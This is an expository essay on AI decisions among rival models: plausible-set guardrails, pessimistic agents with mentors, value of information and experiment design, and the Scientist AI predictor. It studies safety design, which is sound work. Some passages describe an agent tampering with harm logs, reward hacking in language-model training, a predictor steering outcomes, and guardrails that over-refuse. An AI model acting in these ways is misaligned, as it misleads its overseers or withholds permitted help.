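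A positive quantity that never rises on average is unlikely to ever grow much larger than its starting value. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price. If the price had more than a one in ten chance of growing tenfold at some point, an investor could buy, sell if that happened, and make a profit on average. In general, the chance that 1/w ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, w never falls below δ times the prior.

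If α is smaller than that, w always stays above α. The posteriors in the brackets add up to at most 1, so the true theory is always in the set. The highest risk in the set is then at least the risk under the true theory, which is the bound.

The bound holds as long as the true theory keeps a small part of its initial weight, even if it never becomes the most probable. It therefore holds even when no amount of data can tell the theories apart. Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound for independent observations, which uses only the theory with the largest product of posterior and predicted harm. This simpler bound holds only after enough data for the true theory to become more probable than all the others, so it requires theories that data can tell apart.

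Choosing α is difficult because the right value depends on the prior probability of the true theory, which nobody has identified. If A is true, the officials need an α below 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 for a 95% guarantee. Under the simplicity prior that Bengio has suggested, a theory 30 bits long has a prior probability of about one in a billion, so α would have to be below one in 20 billion. The set could then contain billions of theories.

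The set also depends on how people list the models, as does an average that gives every listed model an equal prior. Suppose a colleague splits A into four slight variants with a weight of 0.05 each. With α = 0.1, the first variant would need a weight of at least 0.085 to qualify, so all four drop out. A no longer affects the guardrail, even though nobody's beliefs about the disease have changed.

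### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Ten yes-or-no features describe each arm, and a hidden pattern determines which features pay. An arm's average reward is the number of paying features it has, and each reward varies randomly around that average. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible patterns as equally likely and updates its beliefs after every reward. If a reward exceeds a certain limit, the machine explodes and the game ends. The researchers set the limit at about the average reward expected from the best arm, so an agent seeking high rewards tends to choose the arms most likely to cause an explosion.

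Each game lasted up to 25 steps, and the researchers averaged the results over 10,000 games. They compared four guardrails, each of which blocked any arm whose estimated risk of explosion was above a threshold C. If a guardrail blocked every arm, the game ended.

| Guardrail | Risk estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Risk under the true pattern | Almost no deaths at low C, many at C = 0.1 |
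| Averaging | Posterior average over all patterns | No deaths at low C; at higher C, frequent deaths and mostly less reward than the cheating guardrail |
| Plausible set | Highest risk in the set | Depends strongly on α |
| Single cautious theory | Risk under the pattern with the largest product of posterior and risk | Very cautious, like the plausible set at low α |

Even with the cheating guardrail, many agents died at C = 0.1, because small risks add up. An agent that takes a 10% risk of death 25 times has a 93% chance of dying.

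When α was close to 0, the plausible-set guardrail rejected almost every arm, so the agents rarely died but earned little reward. When α was close to 1, it rejected few arms and the agents often died. At intermediate values, it did about as well as averaging, sometimes worse on both reward and deaths and sometimes better on both. For arms with a 50% chance of exploding, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk when α was high.

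These results are discouraging, but the middling values of α do not really test the bound. Every pattern has a prior of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee needs an α below about 0.00005, and above 0.001 there is no guarantee. With α = 0.1, the set at the start of the game contains only ten of the 1,024 equally probable patterns, and an arbitrary tie-breaking rule determines which ten. The game also suits averaging unusually well, because the computer draws the hidden pattern from the same prior that the agent uses, which makes the agent's weights correct. The argument for caution is strongest when the weights are arbitrary, which the experiment did not test.

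### When the record of harm can fail

A guardrail learns about harm from records, and those records can fit two theories equally well. In one theory, "harm" means that harm has occurred. In the other, it means that someone or something has recorded harm. As long as the recording works, both theories predict the same records, so their relative odds stay the same as in the prior.

If the recording fails, the evidence favours the wrong theory. Suppose a hospital's AI gives "occurred" a probability of 30% and "recorded" 70%. A patient is then injured, but a fault keeps the injury out of the log. If an empty log has a probability of 1% under the first theory and 99% under the second, the probability of "occurred" falls to 0.4%, and the AI becomes nearly certain that only the log matters. An agent that wants to appear safe could then tamper with the log.

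Bengio and colleagues do not expect data to solve this problem, but keeping a set of plausible theories can help. If α is small enough, both theories will probably stay in the set until the first failure. If tampering with the records also counts as harm under the "occurred" theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt. An averaging guardrail might allow it if the prior favoured the "recorded" theory.

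Guarding against the worst plausible model assumes that the guardrail can tell what each model implies about harm. If a model is a large neural network that predicts sensor readings, finding it may be easier than working out whether it predicts an injury or only a certain pattern of readings.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, applied worst-case reasoning to the agent itself. Their agent adds world models to its set in order of probability until the set holds more than a fraction β of the posterior. It then chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest. If Model B has weight 0.8 and Model A has 0.2, the agent considers only B when β is below 0.8, and both models otherwise. Because β refers to total weight, splitting A into four equal variants would not remove it from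 consideration. With β = 0.9, the set would still include three of the variants.

Such an agent would avoid trying anything new, so Cohen and Hutter gave it a mentor, either a person or a program known to be safe. At each step, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates the reward the mentor would get in that world. The agent lets the mentor choose if this reward exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case reward is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of letting the mentor choose falls to zero.

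The main safety result is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event E that has not happened before. The designers need not have thought of E, as long as a world model in the agent's class can compute whether it has happened. The proof relies on underdetermination. It uses a copy of the true model, changed so that all rewards drop to zero forever once E happens. Until then, the copy fits the data exactly as well as the true model, so no evidence can rule it out. If the agent's level of pessimism, β, is high enough, the copy stays in the set of models the agent considers, and every plan that immediately causes E has a worst-case reward of zero. The agent therefore chooses another plan or asks the mentor.

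The probability that this works is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c × w)

where w is the prior of the true model and c is the prior of the changed model divided by w. With w = 0.01 and c = 0.001, a 95% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.9999995. Letting the mentor act alone for a while first would raise the weight of the true model and allow a lower β.

The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so it would also cover the first cure for a disease. Still, the agent does more than imitate its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between rewards of 1 and 1/2. The agent learns to take the larger reward more than half the time, however high β is. The design is a mathematical ideal, since a computer could run it only with a very simple class of models.

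### Caution with recorded data

A practical form of pessimism is common in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from recorded data and cannot experiment. An agent that can experiment often benefits from optimism about unfamiliar actions, because trying them reveals whether they are good. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that optimism backfires offline, because the agent chooses actions that the data hardly cover and never gets to correct its estimates.

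A standard remedy is to train an ensemble of models and lower the reward wherever they disagree. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general formula, which a 2020 method called MOPO made popular:

adjusted reward = predicted reward − λ × disagreement

A larger λ makes the agent more cautious. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), the theoretical benefit of pessimism is that the data no longer have to cover every policy the agent might consider. A pessimistic agent can compete with any policy that the data cover well.

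Ni and colleagues, who built an averaging agent for recorded data, also tried it with penalties of different strengths. These are its average normalised scores:

| Tasks | λ = 0 | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving robots, D4RL data (12) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| Moving robots, NeoRL data (9) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Robot hand (3) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
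| Robot in a maze (4) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

Heavy penalties significantly lowered scores on six of eight low-quality datasets, where the data often did not cover the best actions. But on one dataset of random behaviour, a penalty raised the score from 25 to 48. The comparison also favours using no penalty (λ = 0), because Ni and colleagues tuned the agent's other settings without one. On each of the four groups of tasks, at least one cautious method from other researchers scored higher on average than the averaging agent. Across all six maze tasks, including those left out of the table, the best cautious method that also learns a world model scored 65, while the averaging agent scored 29.

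*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) tests a compromise that uses a pessimistic subset of k models from an ensemble of N. The method's reward estimates stayed below the reward the agent received, as cautious estimates should. But performance fell or stayed level as N grew, and rose or stayed level as k grew. The subset is more extreme when it is a smaller part of the ensemble, so both results suggest that extra pessimism did not help.

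*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the same idea to language models. The method trains a model on human preferences using the lowest reward estimate in an ensemble, so an answer that only some of the estimates favour gets no extra reward.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that caution in one stage of training can increase reward hacking in the next, where a model raises its score without doing the task better. The researchers varied how close they kept a language model to its original behaviour in the first stage, then trained it further to score well on an ensemble of three reward models. Their measure of reward hacking was 31 at the lowest level of caution, 43 at the middle level and 146 at the highest. This is weak evidence, since they tested only three levels. They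 suggest that caution made the model's answers less varied, but the variety they measured after the first stage was nearly the same at all three levels. Staying close to old behaviour is also a different kind of caution from planning for the worst plausible model.

### The cost of caution

If A's true probability is 0.2, full closure leads to an average loss of 40, which is 12 more than the average loss of 28 under partial closure. The officials may think the extra 12 is worth accepting for protection against a loss of 100. If A's true probability is 0.01, the extra average loss is 29.

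A worse problem is that the agent may be unable to take any action. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems, because some simple theories fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. For example, the theory that the next new vaccine will be deadly fits all records of earlier vaccines. A guardrail that keeps this theory in its set will block every new vaccine. Cohen and Hutter's safety proof depends on theories of this kind, so removing all of them would also remove the protection. They also cite a 2003 study by Chris Gaskett, who found that extreme pessimism did agents more harm than good.

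Bengio considers an extra false hypothesis much less dangerous than a missing true one, because the extra one only makes the system too cautious, while the missing one can make it confidently wrong about harm. The system cannot find the missing hypothesis by sampling from its own, since it gives that hypothesis almost no probability. This argument is convincing for a single decision. But developers whose system refuses to do anything useful will be tempted to raise α until it does, and the true theory may then drop out of the set.

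Refusing can also do harm, as when an AI will not recommend a risky drug to a dying patient and the patient dies. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) therefore measures harm relative to what would happen if the system abstained. This helps when the plausible theories predict the same result from doing nothing, but the officials' two models differ on that too.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that, for any non-trivial definition of danger based on what a program does, no guardrail can block every dangerous program without also blocking some harmless ones. The number of harmless programs blocked depends on the guardrail's design, and researchers have proposed several ways to reduce it.

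An agent that is unsure what is safe can ask for help. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent acts alone in states close to those where a mentor has already advised it, and asks in unfamiliar ones. It aims to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor over its whole life. This is a demanding standard, because an agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 steps. The method also requires a mentor who is available and knows what is safe.

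*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) drops the mentor and lets the agent abstain when an input looks unfamiliar. The guarantee gets exponentially worse as the input gains dimensions. If ten examples are enough to make one dimension familiar, two dimensions need 100 and ten dimensions need ten billion. Plaut acknowledges that the result is most meaningful for problems with few dimensions, which excludes most of what a general AI agent would encounter.

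Developers can also set the threshold by testing. *CORA* (2026), a method for agents that operate phone apps, uses test cases in which the developers know which actions were harmful. It picks the most permissive threshold for which

(harmful actions let through + 1)/(number of test cases + 1) ≤ the permitted rate of harm

With 999 test cases and a permitted harm rate of 1%, the threshold must let through no more than nine harmful actions. This keeps the average rate of harm within the limit even if the risk estimates are poor, so the developers can avoid unnecessary caution. But this only holds if future cases resemble the test cases, and a limit of one in a million would require at least 999,999 test cases. The method therefore suits frequent, minor harms better than the rare disasters that motivate worst-case reasoning.

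*From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) replaces refusal with a safer action. A self-driving car that is unsure about the road ahead should pull over rather than stop in its lane, which could cause a crash. Its guardrail steers the agent to stay in states from which some sequence of safe actions is still available. To identify those states, the guardrail has to predict what each action would do, and the plausible models may disagree about that too.

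## The case for experimenting to separate the models

Supporters of experimenting hold that the best response to rival models is to observe something the models predict differently. Committing to the best model, averaging and guarding against the worst case all use only the existing evidence. The health officials could also collect better evidence. Their two models predict the same early case counts, but people stay infectious for ten days on average under Model A and for two and a half under Model B. Following a few dozen patients would show which model is right.

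In 1890 the American geologist Thomas Chamberlin described a "method of multiple working hypotheses". He thought a scientist with a single theory grows fond of it, as a parent does of a child, and then notices mainly the facts that suit it. Working with several theories at once guards against this. In 1964 the biophysicist John Platt made experiments central to the method and called it strong inference. A scientist should list the hypotheses, devise an experiment whose result will exclude at least one, carry it out, and start again with those that remain. Platt believed that molecular biology was advancing unusually fast because its researchers worked this way.

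Few experiments exclude a hypothesis outright, because measurements are noisy and, as Duhem pointed out, a failed prediction may result from an error in some other assumption. In 1967 George Box and William Hill published a rule for choosing the next experiment in such cases, based on how much its result is expected to shift the probabilities of the competing models.

### What an experiment is worth

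Such a rule needs a measure of uncertainty. For two models with probabilities p and 1 − p, the usual one is

uncertainty = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is one bit when the models are equally probable and zero when one of them is certain. The officials give Model A a probability of 0.2, so their uncertainty is 0.72 bits. The expected information gain of an experiment, which the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956, is

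expected information gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty once the result is in

A test that always reveals the true model has an expected information gain of 0.72 bits. Another week of early case counts has almost none, since both models predict the same counts. A result can also be unpredictable without being informative. For example, nobody can predict a coin toss, but its outcome is unrelated to the disease.

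Information gain leaves out what the officials want the information for. The value of information, which the engineer Ronald Howard defined in 1966, includes it:

value of information = expected loss of the best action now − average expected loss of the best action once the result is in

Without a test, the best action is partial closure, with an expected loss of 28. If the officials knew the true model, they would choose full closure under A, with a loss of 40, and partial closure under B, with a loss of 10. Their expected loss would then be 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10 = 16. A decisive test therefore reduces the expected loss by 12, and if running it adds a loss of 5, they should run it. A test that is right 90% of the time still reduces the expected loss by 8.4.

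The decision to test depends much less on the prior than the choice between closures does. If A's probability p is below one third, the test can prevent a wrong choice of partial closure, which costs 60, so it is worth 60p. If p is above one third, the test can prevent an unnecessary full closure, which costs 30, so it is worth 30(1 − p). The test costs 5, so it is worth running for any p between about 8% and 83%. Officials can therefore agree to run it even if they cannot agree on p or defend a particular value, as long as they think p lies in that range.

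The most cautious officials, who look only at the worst loss, would still refuse to test. Testing and then choosing the right closure loses 45 in total if A is true, while going straight to full closure never loses more than 40. Minimax regret gives the more sensible answer here. It favors testing, which has a worst regret of 5, over full closure, which has a worst regret of 30.

### Why more information can be worth less

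Suppose the officials can run only one of two tests. The first sometimes proves that B is true, and the second sometimes proves that A is true. Otherwise, each test is inconclusive.

| | Test that can prove B | Test that can prove A |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a proof | 40% if B is true | 20% if A is true |
| Probability of A after an inconclusive result | 29% | 17% |
| Expected information gain | 0.13 bits | 0.10 bits |
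| Value of information | 0 | 2.4 |

The test that can prove B provides more information, but the officials would choose partial closure whatever the result, because the probability of A never rises above one third. The test that can prove A does so only 4% of the time overall. When it does, the officials switch to full closure and save 60, which makes the test worth 0.04 × 60 = 2.4.

The value of a test also depends on the stakes. If every loss were ten times as large, a decisive test would be worth ten times as much, but its expected information gain would still be 0.72 bits.

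An advantage of information gain is that it counts partial progress. For example, if a test is right only 60% of the time, one result pointing to A raises the probability of A from 20% to 27%. That is not enough to change the decision, so a single test has no value on its own, but a second result pointing to A raises the probability to 36%, which is enough. An agent that calculates the value of one test at a time would therefore never start testing, although it would if it counted information gain. Planning several tests ahead solves the problem but takes far more computing.

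Murphy shows that expected information gain is a special case of the value of information. The two are equal when the only decision is what probability to report for each model and the report is graded with a logarithmic score. This case fits a scientist who wants to know which model is true. For someone who wants good forecasts, the appropriate measure is how much an experiment is expected to improve those forecasts, and there is no need to distinguish between two models that agree on all of them.

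Friston and colleagues instead have the agent score each plan by adding the information it should yield, including information about which model is right, to the value of the outcomes it should produce. Information then raises a plan's score even if it will never change a decision. This suits an agent that does not yet know what its tasks will be, but how much the agent gives up for information depends on how strongly its designers state its preferences.

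### The Model Discovery Agent

The mathematics assumes that somebody has already written down the models. Murphy built the Model Discovery Agent to do that too. It starts with a few experimental results and then works in a cycle:

1. A language model reads a description of the problem and the results so far, and writes candidate models as equations or short programs. In the chemistry tests, up to twelve of its proposals joined nine standard laws.
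2. Numerical software fits each candidate's parameters, estimates its marginal likelihood and converts the estimates into weights.
3. The agent searches for the experiment about which the weighted candidates disagree most, and runs it.
4. If the leading model fits badly, the language model proposes more candidates. In chemistry it sees which models have already failed and by how much. The agent weighs the newcomers, drops the weakest candidates and returns to the third step.

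The language model doesn't calculate probabilities, but it can still influence them because it sets each parameter's allowed range after seeing data. Murphy warns that a narrow range around the best fit can inflate a model's marginal likelihood.

Exact information gain is slow to compute, so the agent uses a simpler score:

disagreement = the sum over models of weight × (model's prediction − average prediction)² ÷ variance of the measurement noise

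The officials' average prediction of the infectious period is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 4 days. If the patient study has a standard error of one day, its score is 0.2 × 6² + 0.8 × 1.5² = 9. Counting cases until 1% of the population has caught the disease scores only about 0.014 with a standard error of 0.01, because A predicts growth of 0.197 a day and B predicts 0.194.

### How the agent performed

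Murphy tested the agent on three kinds of simulated system, each with a small budget of experiments.

| | Enzyme reactions | Diabetes patients | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated systems | 57 | 30 | 6 |
| Experiments given at the start | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Experiments the agent chose | 22 | 4 | 8 |
| What it could vary | Seven settings, such as temperature and acidity | Size and timing of a meal and an insulin dose | Pattern of electric current |

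In the enzyme tests, the agent had to find the law that gives the speed of a reaction. A run passed if its error under new conditions was below 0.05. With 25 experiments, 78% of the agent's runs passed, compared with 16% for LLM-AutoSciLab, a system that combines a language model with an automatic search for equations.

Some of that success came from the choice of experiments. On twelve of the reactions, the agent's squared error after 15 chosen experiments was about a third of what it was after 15 random ones. A language model that predicted results directly, without writing down any law, did slightly better with experiments it had picked itself than with the agent's.

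The agent lost to LLM-AutoSciLab on one of the reactions that Murphy shows in detail. The speed of that reaction is proportional to a power of the concentration, so it keeps rising with concentration. After 15 experiments, the agent had settled on a law in which the speed levels off. The two laws have almost the same shape at low concentrations but diverge at high ones. The agent's error was 0.115, which fails the test, while LLM-AutoSciLab's was 0.018. LLM-AutoSciLab tended to propose power laws, which helped it here but hurt it on a reaction with an inhibitor and a temperature effect. There it proposed a law containing the temperature to the power of 25.8, and its error was 0.75, compared with 0.033 for the agent.

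The virtual diabetes patients come from a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepted as a substitute for animal trials of insulin control. The agent built a separate model for each patient and then predicted the effects of twelve new combinations of meal and insulin. It predicted blood sugar better than all the competing methods, but only tied with simpler statistical methods on insulin levels. For one patient, disagreement between models made up 38% of the variance in the blood sugar forecast after two experiments and less than 0.001% after six, because one model then had 99.8% of the weight. This shows that the experiments separated the candidate models, but the leading model could still be wrong.

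Each simulated neuron was a standard cell with one extra mechanism, such as a current that appears only after the voltage has dropped far below its resting level. The first two experiments used brief or weak pulses, which hardly revealed these mechanisms. The agent had to find stimulation patterns that did, for instance by lowering the voltage before stimulating the cell.

After ten recordings of one neuron, the agent's error was 0.38, while a simpler variant's was 7.41. Both versions used the same recordings, so the choice of experiments does not explain the difference. The simpler variant ignored the random opening and closing of the cell's ion channels and used a cruder method of weighing the models. In a related demonstration with two candidate mechanisms, ignoring that randomness made the wrong one look more probable when the cell had few channels. A well-chosen experiment is therefore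 of little use to an agent that gets the likelihood wrong.

### Prediction or the true mechanism

Murphy scored the agent on its predictions for new experiments rather than on whether it recovered the true mechanism, because different hidden mechanisms can predict nearly the same results for every intervention. Posner and colleagues argue that prediction alone is not scientific discovery. They cite a study by Keyon Vafa and colleagues in which networks accurately predicted the paths of planets without learning Newtonian mechanics.

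Scoring predictions is reasonable for an agent that has to act, as long as the scored experiments resemble its later actions. Murphy's tests used new combinations of meals and insulin but not, for example, a new drug. Two models could agree on every meal and insulin dose but disagree about the drug, and the score would not show it. Murphy accepts that a finite set of such tests does not establish what causes what.

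*ATLAS* (Éltető, Stachenfeld and colleagues, 2026) did check for the mechanism. Its system experiments on a simulated learner that repeatedly chooses between options, some of which give a reward. Each experiment is a schedule that fixes in advance which choices will be rewarded on each turn. The system trains small neural networks on the learner's past choices, with different penalties for complexity so that the networks represent different hypotheses. It then changes the schedule one reward at a time and keeps each change that makes the networks' predictions differ more.

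The resulting schedules look different from those psychologists usually design. To distinguish a slow learner from a faster one, the system switched which option was rewarded whenever the two learners began to behave alike. It also withheld one reward in the middle of a winning streak, on the same turn in all ten repetitions.

The researchers tried the system on two simulated learners with different internal structures, both of which the networks could represent. After 100 experiments, it had found the correct structure in all eight runs for each learner. Random experiments took 1,000 to do the same. Schedules like those experts use also took 1,000 for one learner and never succeeded for the other. Éltető and colleagues cite earlier studies in which random experiments beat chosen ones because the candidate models were too restrictive, and the agent kept collecting data where its wrong models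 happened to disagree.

A benchmark can score the choice of experiments separately from the predictions. For *BoxingGym*, Gandhi, Li and colleagues (2025) created ten simulated environments from fields such as ecology and psychology. Because they knew the true model in each one, they could calculate the expected information gain of any experiment and compare a language model's choice with the best of 100 random ones. Of the six language models they tested, GPT-4o chose the most informative experiments. Qwen-32B predicted well in some environments despite choosing less informative experiments, so good predictions don't guarantee that a model chooses experiments well.

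Background knowledge often made the predictions worse. When the researchers described the problem in plain terms, a language model sometimes made a strong assumption, such as that a signal fades symmetrically around the centre of the map, and kept it after further experiments. This is the attachment to a first theory that Chamberlin warned about. The language models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

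Murphy later ran the Model Discovery Agent on seven of these environments with a newer language model. In one, where the task was to locate hidden sources of a signal, experiments chosen by disagreement did no better than random ones. A version that also tried to reduce uncertainty about the sources' positions did worse than random, because it kept measuring next to a single suspected source.

### When the deciding experiment is out of reach

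Experiments take time, and delay can do harm. If the officials follow patients for ten days and do nothing else, the number of cases will grow about sevenfold. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where a computer can check a candidate solution with almost no effort, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. The automated systems mostly don't account for the time and resources that experiments require. The Model Discovery Agent treats every experiment as equally expensive, and Gandhi and colleagues list as a shortcoming of their benchmark that it doesn't consider limited resources.

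The most informative experiment may also be the most harmful. The officials could separate A from B by letting the epidemic run, since the models predict very different peaks. A score that ranks experiments only by how much the models disagree about the result leaves out the deaths this would cause. It may even favour dangerous experiments, because models disagree widely when one predicts a disaster and another does not. A value-of-information calculation can avoid this only if it includes the harm done by the experiment itself.

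Sometimes the cautious action is also a good experiment. Suppose full closure cuts contacts by somewhere between 80% and 95%. Cases would then halve every 8 to 17 days under A and about every two days under B. These rates are so different that officials could tell A from B without knowing exactly how much contacts had fallen, which they would need to know after a partial closure. They could begin with full closure and relax it within a week or so if cases fell quickly. This would protect against A without committing them to a long closure if B is true.

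When an experiment is impossible, observation can still separate the models if they predict different observations. Astronomers couldn't move Mercury to see how its orbit would respond, but they could look for the hypothesized planet Vulcan near the Sun during total eclipses.

The hardest case is when two models predict the same results for every experiment the agent can perform, so every experiment has an expected information gain of zero. Intervening does not always help. For example, a doctor can give a healthy patient larger, smaller or more frequent doses of the drug that leaves the blood through the kidneys and the liver. Each dose is an intervention, but the concentration in the blood still depends on the two elimination rates only through their sum.

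This does no harm if the doctor will only treat healthy patients. It becomes dangerous when the agent plans an action beyond anything it has been able to test, such as treating a patient whose kidneys have failed.

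## The case for reporting the surviving models and leaving the choice to people

When no available experiment can separate the models, or the decision cannot wait for one, an AI system can still tell people which models survive and what each one implies. Suppose the health officials ask the system in week four which closure to choose. The answer depends on how probable Model A is, which nobody can work out from the case counts, and on how bad an overflowing hospital is compared with a closed school, a value judgment that no data could settle. On this view, the system should set out both models and let the officials choose, since they are accountable for the result.

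Some supporters of this view are mainly concerned with what AI systems claim, and others with what they do.

### One story in place of many

McCormick uses the term "narrative collapse" for when a language model reduces a set of mechanisms that all fit the data to one story, which people then take as established. In the epidemic example, a system might report Model B's prediction that halving contacts will bring cases down, without mentioning Model A.

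A longer answer can have the same fault if it lists several explanations for the outbreak without mentioning that two of them cannot both be true. McCormick considers a list adequate only if readers can tell which mechanisms exclude each other, what each one assumes, which conclusions hold under all of them, and what evidence would distinguish them. He also thinks a single measure of uncertainty can mislead readers into thinking that more data of the same kind would reduce the uncertainty.

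Follow-up questions can make the problem worse. Once a system has named a mechanism, users ask why it operates and what would happen if something changed. Answers in a conversation are expected to be consistent, so later ones tend to build on the first instead of reconsidering it. McCormick grants that scientists do this too, but language models make such explanations quick and easy to produce in large numbers. He leaves open how often this happens in current systems.

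The problem also arises without a language model. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) trained several models that all predicted with low error, then used SHAP, a standard method, to measure how much each input mattered. The explanations differed, and even the order of importance could change from model to model, so an analyst who had trained only one would have seen only one ranking.

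### What a report should contain

McCormick proposes three standards. First, every explanation of a mechanism should come with a "mechanism card", a short appendix that states what the researchers assume about the mechanism and the measurements, and what those assumptions leave unidentified. The card must also include at least one falsifier, a test whose result could rule the mechanism out. Second, if the data do not identify an answer, the system should give a "multiplicity statement", which describes the compatible mechanisms or answers and marks the conclusions they share. Third, researchers should check a claimed mechanism with a discriminating test, such as an intervention or a new setting, because held-out data of the same kind cannot separate the candidate mechanisms.

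A report on the epidemic could be quite short:

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Will halving contacts bring cases down? |
| Assumptions about the disease | People mix evenly, recovery gives immunity, and people stay infectious for 2.5 to 10 days on average |
| Assumption about the counts | Testing catches a constant share of infections |
| Same under all surviving models | If nothing changes, early cases double every three and a half days; a full closure stops the epidemic |
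| Different between models | After contacts halve, cases could do anything from doubling every two weeks to halving every week |
| Answer | Yes, if people stay infectious for less than five days on average; otherwise no |
| Discriminating test | Test a few dozen patients daily until they stop shedding the virus |
| Falsifier | An average infectious period outside the assumed range |

The five-day limit follows from the equations. Early growth of 0.2 a day means the contact rate is g + 0.2, where g is the recovery rate. After contacts halve, growth is (g + 0.2)/2 − g, or 0.1 − g/2, which is negative when g is above 0.2. The officials therefore only need to know whether the average infectious period is longer or shorter than five days, not which model is true. Grouping models by their answers also keeps a report readable when thousands of models survive.

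The system could add its 80% probability for short infections, as long as it labels the figure as a prior.

McCormick answers several objections to this kind of reporting. One is that identification is too strict a standard, because useful science often proceeds on partial evidence. He agrees that a range or a failed alternative can justify provisional action, but he wants people to label such evidence accurately. He requires identification only for claims to have discovered a general mechanism.

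Some object that narrative collapse is just a fault of the user interface. He replies that it partly is, but that better interfaces also need standards for what a system must report. Others argue that one representative mechanism is enough if all the mechanisms that fit the data give the same answer. He accepts this for the question asked, but a full story usually contains other claims that the evidence doesn't support. For example, an AI that recommends full closure may add that people stay infectious for ten days. Even if the recommendation is sound under both models, employers could use the unsupported ten-day figure to set sick leave.

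### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The other form of the view concerns action. Its main example is Bengio's Scientist AI, a proposed system with no goals of its own. LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, is developing the idea. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* gives its most detailed design.

The central part is a neural network called the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the Predictor returns 0.05. The designers want to train the Predictor towards the Bayesian posterior, using an error measure that is zero only when every answer equals the posterior probability.

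The training data separate facts from claims. Measurements, program outputs and mathematical proofs enter as facts. Nearly everything else enters as a record of who said something and when. For example, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society said the Earth constantly accelerates upwards, which is a true record even though the claim is false. To explain why somebody made a claim, the Predictor must consider whether the claim is true, along with other possible reasons. A user can then ask about the fact itself, and the answer should be the Predictor's own estimate instead of an imitation of what people write.

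Training also gives no reward for the effects of the Predictor's answers. LawZero illustrates the danger of such rewards with a footballer in Brazil's World Cup team who has to forecast the result. He can be right by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly. A network could learn something similar if its developers rewarded it for forecasts that came true after release. The Predictor therefore learns from a fixed set of data, and developers must not choose between versions based on the effects of each version's answers. The Predictor can still predict the effects of actions, including the effects of releasing its own answers.

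An outer program, the scaffold, makes the decisions by following explicit rules that people can inspect. Before releasing an answer, it uses the Predictor to compare the odds of a specified harm with and without the release, and withholds the answer if the logarithm of the odds rises by a set amount. If a release would raise the probability of harm from 0.1% to 1%, the odds would rise about tenfold and their natural logarithm by 2.3. A threshold of 0.7, which lets the odds roughly double, would block it. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% probability that they would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds it.

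Some forecasts affect what they predict. A forecast that a bank will fail can make customers withdraw their money, while a forecast that it is safe can keep them calm, so whichever forecast is published may come true. Accuracy alone therefore can't determine which one the Predictor should give. Choosing between them means deciding what should happen, and the design leaves that choice to the scaffold, which may select the forecast with the lower risk of harm.

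A Predictor alone would not meet McCormick's standards. If the officials asked whether halving contacts will work, it might return 80%, and they would not learn that this number came from a prior. The design partly remedies this with a second component, the Explainer, which proposes statements relevant to the question. The system can show these statements with its answer, and the officials can then ask for the probability given a short infection and given a long one.

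### What the safety argument proves

The main theorem in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* is about the risk that training accidentally produces a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor is dangerous if its answers, even after the scaffold has withheld some, raise the log-odds of a specified harm above a chosen limit. The researchers sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands by how large their training error is. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and let C be the most by which training multiplies that share. Then at every stage of training,

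probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. This bound holds because, after training, the dangerous share of each band is at most C × R, so the average over all the bands is too.

The theorem is therefore only as reassuring as the reasons for thinking that C and R are small, and nobody can calculate either directly. The researchers argue that R is small because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. Suppose a chatbot could harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 replies to each. If 1% of Predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the dangerous share would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The researchers offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence, but the share is this small only because the mistakes are independent.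 One false general belief, such as that long conversations never harm anybody, could cause all 10,000 mistakes. The researchers note that broad errors tend to move a Predictor into a different band, but R is the largest share in any band, so a large dangerous share in that band would still make R large.

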